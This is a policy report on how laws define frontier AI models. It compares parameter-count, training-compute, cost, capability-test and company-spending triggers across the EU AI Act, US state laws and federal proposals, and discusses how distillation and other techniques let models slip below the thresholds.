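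Someone who modifies another company's model rarely takes on that company's duties, though. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only after using more than a third of the original training compute to modify it. Running some sample text through a model and then deleting experts takes almost no compute, so nobody has to document the pruned model, although the original developer must still document the original.

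The Commission counts every training operation equally, whatever its precision, and the state laws likewise count integer and floating-point operations together. This overstates the capability of some models trained at low precision. The 1-bit model with 31 billion parameters that Maskey and colleagues trained performed like a full-precision model of about 10 billion, but its developer would have to report the compute used to train all 31 billion. Discounting low-precision operations would be more accurate, but the equal count seems the better choice because a discount would give developers an easy way to stay under the threshold. They could train in 8 bits, report half the total and lose very little quality.

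### The missing teacher

Compute thresholds handle distillation badly. The Commission explicitly lets developers leave out the compute that trained the teacher. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, the whole process takes about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, including 5.9 × 10^23 to train the teacher. Leaving out the teacher's training reduces the count to 1.9 × 10^23, about a quarter of the total, which covers the student's training and the teacher's passes over the student's text. For the lower tier, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's own parameters. That may exclude the teacher's passes too, which would leave 4.8 × 10^22 and put the student below the 10^23 threshold.

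The rule on synthetic data creates another gap. The compute used to generate a teacher model's answers counts toward the student model's total if the answers are private but not if they are publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. A student model trained on published reasoning traces therefore has a lower official total than an identical model trained on the same traces when they are private.

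Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would cause the opposite error. Every student of a teacher trained with 10^26 operations would count as a frontier model, even one with half a billion parameters that could barely answer an exam question. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, had this fault because it classed any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, with no minimum cost.

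The $5 million minimum in the June 2025 version went too far the other way. If an hour on an H100 costs $2 and the chip runs at half its rated speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Distilling R1's reasoning into a 32-billion-parameter student took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost little more than $2,000. Adding the student's original training, for which Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, would bring the total to about $3.9 million, still below the minimum. The clause would also have missed R1's students because R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the 10^26 that the act required of a teacher. New York's legislators gave up less than it seems when they removed the clause, because it would have caught only unusually expensive students of the very largest models.

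### Compute spent on answers

These laws count much of the compute that makes long reasoning possible, but none counts the compute that users spend when they run a model. New York's definition includes reinforcement learning, and the Commission includes the compute a developer uses to generate private reasoning traces for training. A model's official total stops growing once the developer releases the model.

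Generating an answer takes far less compute than training a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so writing a 10,000-token answer takes about 10^15 FLOP. A thousand attempts at the same problem take about 10^18 FLOP, or one ten-millionth of the compute used to train the model. Those extra attempts can solve problems that the model usually fails, so a model below a regulatory threshold can match one above it if its user runs more attempts.

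Legislators could hardly add this compute to a trigger that has to work before training begins, because the amount depends on what users do later. The developer of an open-weight model may never find out what that is. Legislators could lower the threshold to allow for this compute, but a fixed allowance would suit only some uses of a model.

### More models above the line

The 10^26 line was meant to cover very few models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At half their peak speed, 20,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in just under four months, and newer chips are faster. If the projection is right, most models legally classed as "frontier models" in 2030 will be well behind the frontier. The revenue test keeps the heavier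 duties away from small companies but doesn't reduce the number of models covered, so a large company would have duties for each of its models above the line, including the mediocre ones.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation and require it to consider doing so at least every two years. The department could not lower the threshold, even though the bill requires it to take account of algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a dangerous ability and so may call for a lower one. The US government also kept raising its export limits on computers, and they remained ineffective.

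Other texts differ in who can change the threshold. The European Commission can adjust the EU's 10^25 threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another federal proposal, with a 10^26 threshold, under which the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it. The White House's June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing set no number and, according to Crowell & Moring, left the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

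### Checking the figure

The Institute for Law & AI lists ease of verification among the strengths of training compute. Developers can verify the total easily because they know the model's design and have the logs, but it is harder for outsiders, who can't determine it from the weights.

Even with the records, two accepted methods can give very different estimates. The Commission lets developers either multiply the number of chips by their running time, rated speed and average utilisation, or use the formula based on parameters and tokens. It used the chip method for the one-billion-parameter language model in its table, assuming 50% utilisation, and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the formula to give that result, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the table. More likely, the chips ran well below half their rated speed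 or spent some of those hours on other work, so the actual total could be several times lower than the estimate.

Under the guidelines, a developer's estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A model whose training actually used between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have an acceptable estimate on either side of the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in that range. Developers must document their method and assumptions, and the Commission can demand that information, so a dispute over such a model would at least start from a written calculation.

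### A first filter

Heim and Koessler propose compute thresholds as a first filter and leave decisions about safeguards to tests of the finished model, so their defence does not require compute to measure danger. The Institute for Law & AI adds that compute is hard to manipulate and is more closely tied to performance than any other measurable input.

Most techniques that defeat a parameter-count threshold are less of a problem for a training-compute threshold. Over-training raises the compute total, and quantization and pruning leave it unchanged. Sparse models and better algorithms weaken the compute threshold, but gradually, and officials who have the power to change it can correct for them. Distillation is the serious exception, because the student model's total omits most of the compute behind its abilities, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

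A first filter also needs a second stage to correct its errors, and not every law has one. The EU lets developers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. The three state laws have no such correction, so they exclude a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations however capable it is, and cover a weak one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. These errors are tolerable for duties to publish plans and report incidents, but harder to defend for the yearly audits in Illinois.

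The consequences would be greatest under the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That finding would rest on evidence about the model's behaviour and abilities, but the power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary could not suspend a distilled model trained with a hundredth as much compute, even with the same evidence against it.

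## Capability tests and rules aimed at companies

Parameter counts and training compute measure what went into a model. Legislators could instead base rules on tests of what the finished model can do, or stop classifying models and regulate the companies that build the most advanced ones. The EU and the US government already rely partly on capability, and several American laws and bills include a test of company size.

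### Capability in the EU's upper tier

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has these capabilities.

A developer who wants to rebut that presumption must supply the evidence. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. It also advises developers to describe the model's architecture, training data and number of parameters, so the count plays a small role as supporting evidence. The Commission then considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, along with anything else that affects its abilities. It does not accept safeguards as an argument, because a model that needs them still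 poses the risk.

The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It weighs the criteria in Annex XIII and says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents. The developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be a natural candidate, since its estimated compute is just under the threshold and it has ranked among the global top ten. The Commission could also designate a distilled model, whatever its size or compute.

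There appears to be no public report that the Commission has designated a model below the compute threshold or accepted a challenge for one above it. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, officials must publish a list of models with systemic risk but need not announce successful challenges. Outsiders cannot yet judge how well designations and challenges correct the threshold's errors.

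The comparison with "the most advanced models" also has a weakness. The Commission expects the level to rise over time, which keeps the tier small, but an ability doesn't become less dangerous when newer models overtake it. If a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid, an open model that reached the same level six months later could too, and more people would have it. The Commission could still designate the open model for its impact, but the definition of high-impact capabilities would no longer cover it.

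Under Article 52, a developer may rebut the presumption only when notifying the Commission, and may request reassessment only of a model that the Commission designated. If a model was at the frontier when its developer gave notice but has since fallen far behind, the developer seems to have no clear way to get it out of the tier.

### A classified threshold in the United States

President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" within 60 days. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

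Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement.

Unlike a parameter count, this definition measures a dangerous skill directly. A small distilled model that could break into computer systems would qualify, while a huge, weak model such as M6-10T would not. But the benchmarks in the order cover only cyber skills, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen might not qualify if it were poor at hacking.

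Officials have published very little since. The coverage threshold is classified, and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). According to people briefed on the framework, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release.

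The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records. In September the government released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything of substance (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director told the group that four government bodies were withholding all 30 records they had found, a total of 60 pages. The index of those records lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). In August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

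A developer can count a model's parameters in minutes but can't work out from public information whether this framework covers it. Secrecy does stop developers from tuning a model to score just below the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a sensible compromise, in which the government would publish the categories of capability that lead to coverage, the standard of evidence and the decision process, but keep some technical details of the tests classified.

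The NSA director both helps set the standard and applies it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside is in a position to catch errors. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, since they don't depend on developers for money.

Excluding open models leaves a large gap. Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, the kind of skill the order targets. A review could cover an open model before its developer publishes the weights, but it can't do much about weights that are already public.

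This undefined trigger may be tolerable if the framework only invites companies to share their models, but it is much harder to defend if officials use it to decide when a company may release one. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only.

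### A definition that an agency updates

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to write a capability-based definition of frontier models and update it regularly. CAISI would consult companies and choose capabilities relevant to the harms that frontier laws target, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Maldonado points out that the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10^26 operations before any model on the market had reached it. The first to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025.

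CAISI's definition could track danger more closely than a ranking can. SB 1047's dropped capability clause tied performance to a 2024 standard, and China's top-ten test depends on who else is competing. CAISI could instead keep a skill on its list for as long as the skill remained dangerous. But Maldonado does not specify the skills or the scores, which are the hardest part.

Companies and legislators also worry about giving an agency the power to redefine its own remit. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) identify three obstacles in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI: companies can't plan around sudden changes, the agency may extend the law to things legislators never intended, and it may lack the necessary expertise. They recommend reviews on a fixed schedule, advance notice, and a clause that limits what updates may cover.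 Under their sample wording, updates could cover only the most advanced models in at least one domain, or models that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. The second criterion would let the agency cover a small specialised model that was mediocre at everything else.

### What a capability test can miss

A developer can't measure a model's abilities before training it. Forecasts from earlier models help, but in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to assess. Tests done after training are early enough for the order's 30-day review, but too late for duties that apply during training.

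Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if regulation applies only when someone finds a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look for it, or not to disclose what they find. This would harm the public, which depends heavily on developers for information about their models. Government testers can reduce the problem, but under a voluntary scheme they see only what a company submits.

Test results depend on how hard the testers try and on the tools around the model. The small Qwen model in the distillation experiments solved most AIME problems when it had enough attempts but very few on the first, so a tester who allowed one attempt would badly underestimate what someone with time for many could do with it. In *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, by Ferren and Nguyen, Nguyen argues that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated tests could become a powerful cyber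 tool inside an automated system. Nguyen would therefore have the NSA assess the whole system, including the software and data connected to the model.

Developers can also game a test by training a model to refuse certain questions. This could lower its score, much as frequent refusals seem to have lowered Li's size estimate for Claude Opus. If the weights are open, a user might then retrain the model to answer those questions.

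These faults are serious, but better tools, more attempts and a wider range of tests can find a skill that a first test missed, while a more careful parameter count can't.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on a developer's spending instead of a classification of its models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on models trained on broad data for a wide range of intellectual tasks would count towards the total.

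Their case starts with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the same month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It improved on earlier models by reasoning before it answered. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's compute threshold. A trigger based on the company would have covered both models because OpenAI made them both.

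Some of the risks they describe don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government could use to build its own advanced models, or fail to screen an employee who later sabotages its safety systems. A weak model with dangerous biological knowledge might be harmless until someone at the company connects it to a capable agent that lacks that knowledge. Hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large one.

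Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions partly because financial products change quickly. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a drug doesn't normally change after it leaves the factory, whereas developers update AI models constantly.

A company trigger also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. These would be likely under a duty to report on each new model, because developers fine-tune, combine and modify existing ones. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities in the models it is training, storing or deploying.

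A company could get below a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt to do this would be obvious. A spending trigger is harder to apply to a conglomerate, which would have to separate its spending on general AI from its other research.

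### What a company trigger misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule could miss dangerous models outside the largest firms and say they have no very good answer. If such models spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan would favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They think strict limits on who may possess or use a model might become necessary but would threaten personal liberty.

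Distillation makes this gap larger than the cost of frontier research suggests. A company could make 250 models like R1's 32-billion-parameter student in a year, at about $3.9 million each, and stay below $1 billion. At the same price of $2 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $112 million, so a company could in principle do eight and remain exempt. In practice, salaries and failed experiments would use up much of that budget, but a well-funded newcomer could still train a model above every American compute threshold without triggering the sample rule.

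Arnold and Bernardo argued against developer-level thresholds three months before the Carnegie paper appeared. They think the special risks of foundation models come from the models themselves, while the companies behind them vary considerably. They prefer a compute threshold, combined with other measures, "at present" because it is clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk. They accept that the compute used to generate answers matters, but note that when two models use the same amount, the one with more training compute still tends to do better.

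One proposal, like Heim and Koessler's, would use compute as a first filter and follow it with capability tests. For distilled models, the scope of a rule would depend on its purpose. A developer could file one set of paperwork for a family of similar models, but rules meant to prevent particular harms might have to cover every distilled version.

The disagreement is partly about which duties a law should impose. A company trigger suits rules on staff screening, internal security and governance, which concern the company whatever it is training. It is much less suited to rules meant to keep dangerous models from the public, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that built it.

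### The triggers side by side

The table rates each trigger on the requirements from the start of this report. It also rates each one on whether a company can tell in advance if a rule covers it, a requirement that Arnold and Bernardo add. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Requirement | Parameter count | Training compute | Training cost | Capability tests | Company spending or revenue |
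|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Poorly | Moderately | Poorly to moderately | Well, for the skills tested | Poorly to moderately |
| Available before training | Yes | Yes, as an estimate | Yes, as an estimate | Only as a forecast | Yes |
| Outsiders can check it | Easily with open weights, otherwise hard | With data-centre records | With company accounts | With access to the model | With company accounts |
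| Hard to evade | No | Mostly, except by distillation | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Stays meaningful over time | No | With regular updates | No, because prices fall | With new tests | Mostly |
| Developer can tell if covered | Yes, if the rule specifies total or active | Yes, except near the threshold | Mostly | Only after testing | Yes |
| Spares small developers | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes |

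Heim and Koessler rated parameter counts medium on evasion. The rating in the table is worse because developers now over-train and distil models for ordinary commercial reasons.

Capability tests are worst at giving an early answer that a developer can work out alone, which is what a parameter count does best. A trigger based on the company also gives an early answer, and it holds up better as technology changes. But it provides little information about any particular model, and exempting small developers becomes a flaw when one of them has a dangerous model.

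Several proposals combine triggers because each type fails in different cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a hybrid in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* defines frontier models by a combination of compute, cost, evaluation performance, revenue and research spending, and exempts start-ups and very small companies.

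Such an exemption limits the harm from errors in the other measures, but it applies even when a capability test has found a dangerous skill. A small company with a strong distilled model would be exempt simply because it is small, as a small model was under Biden's definition. Legislators could avoid this by exempting small companies only from duties such as audits and published plans, not from safeguards that a test result shows to be necessary.
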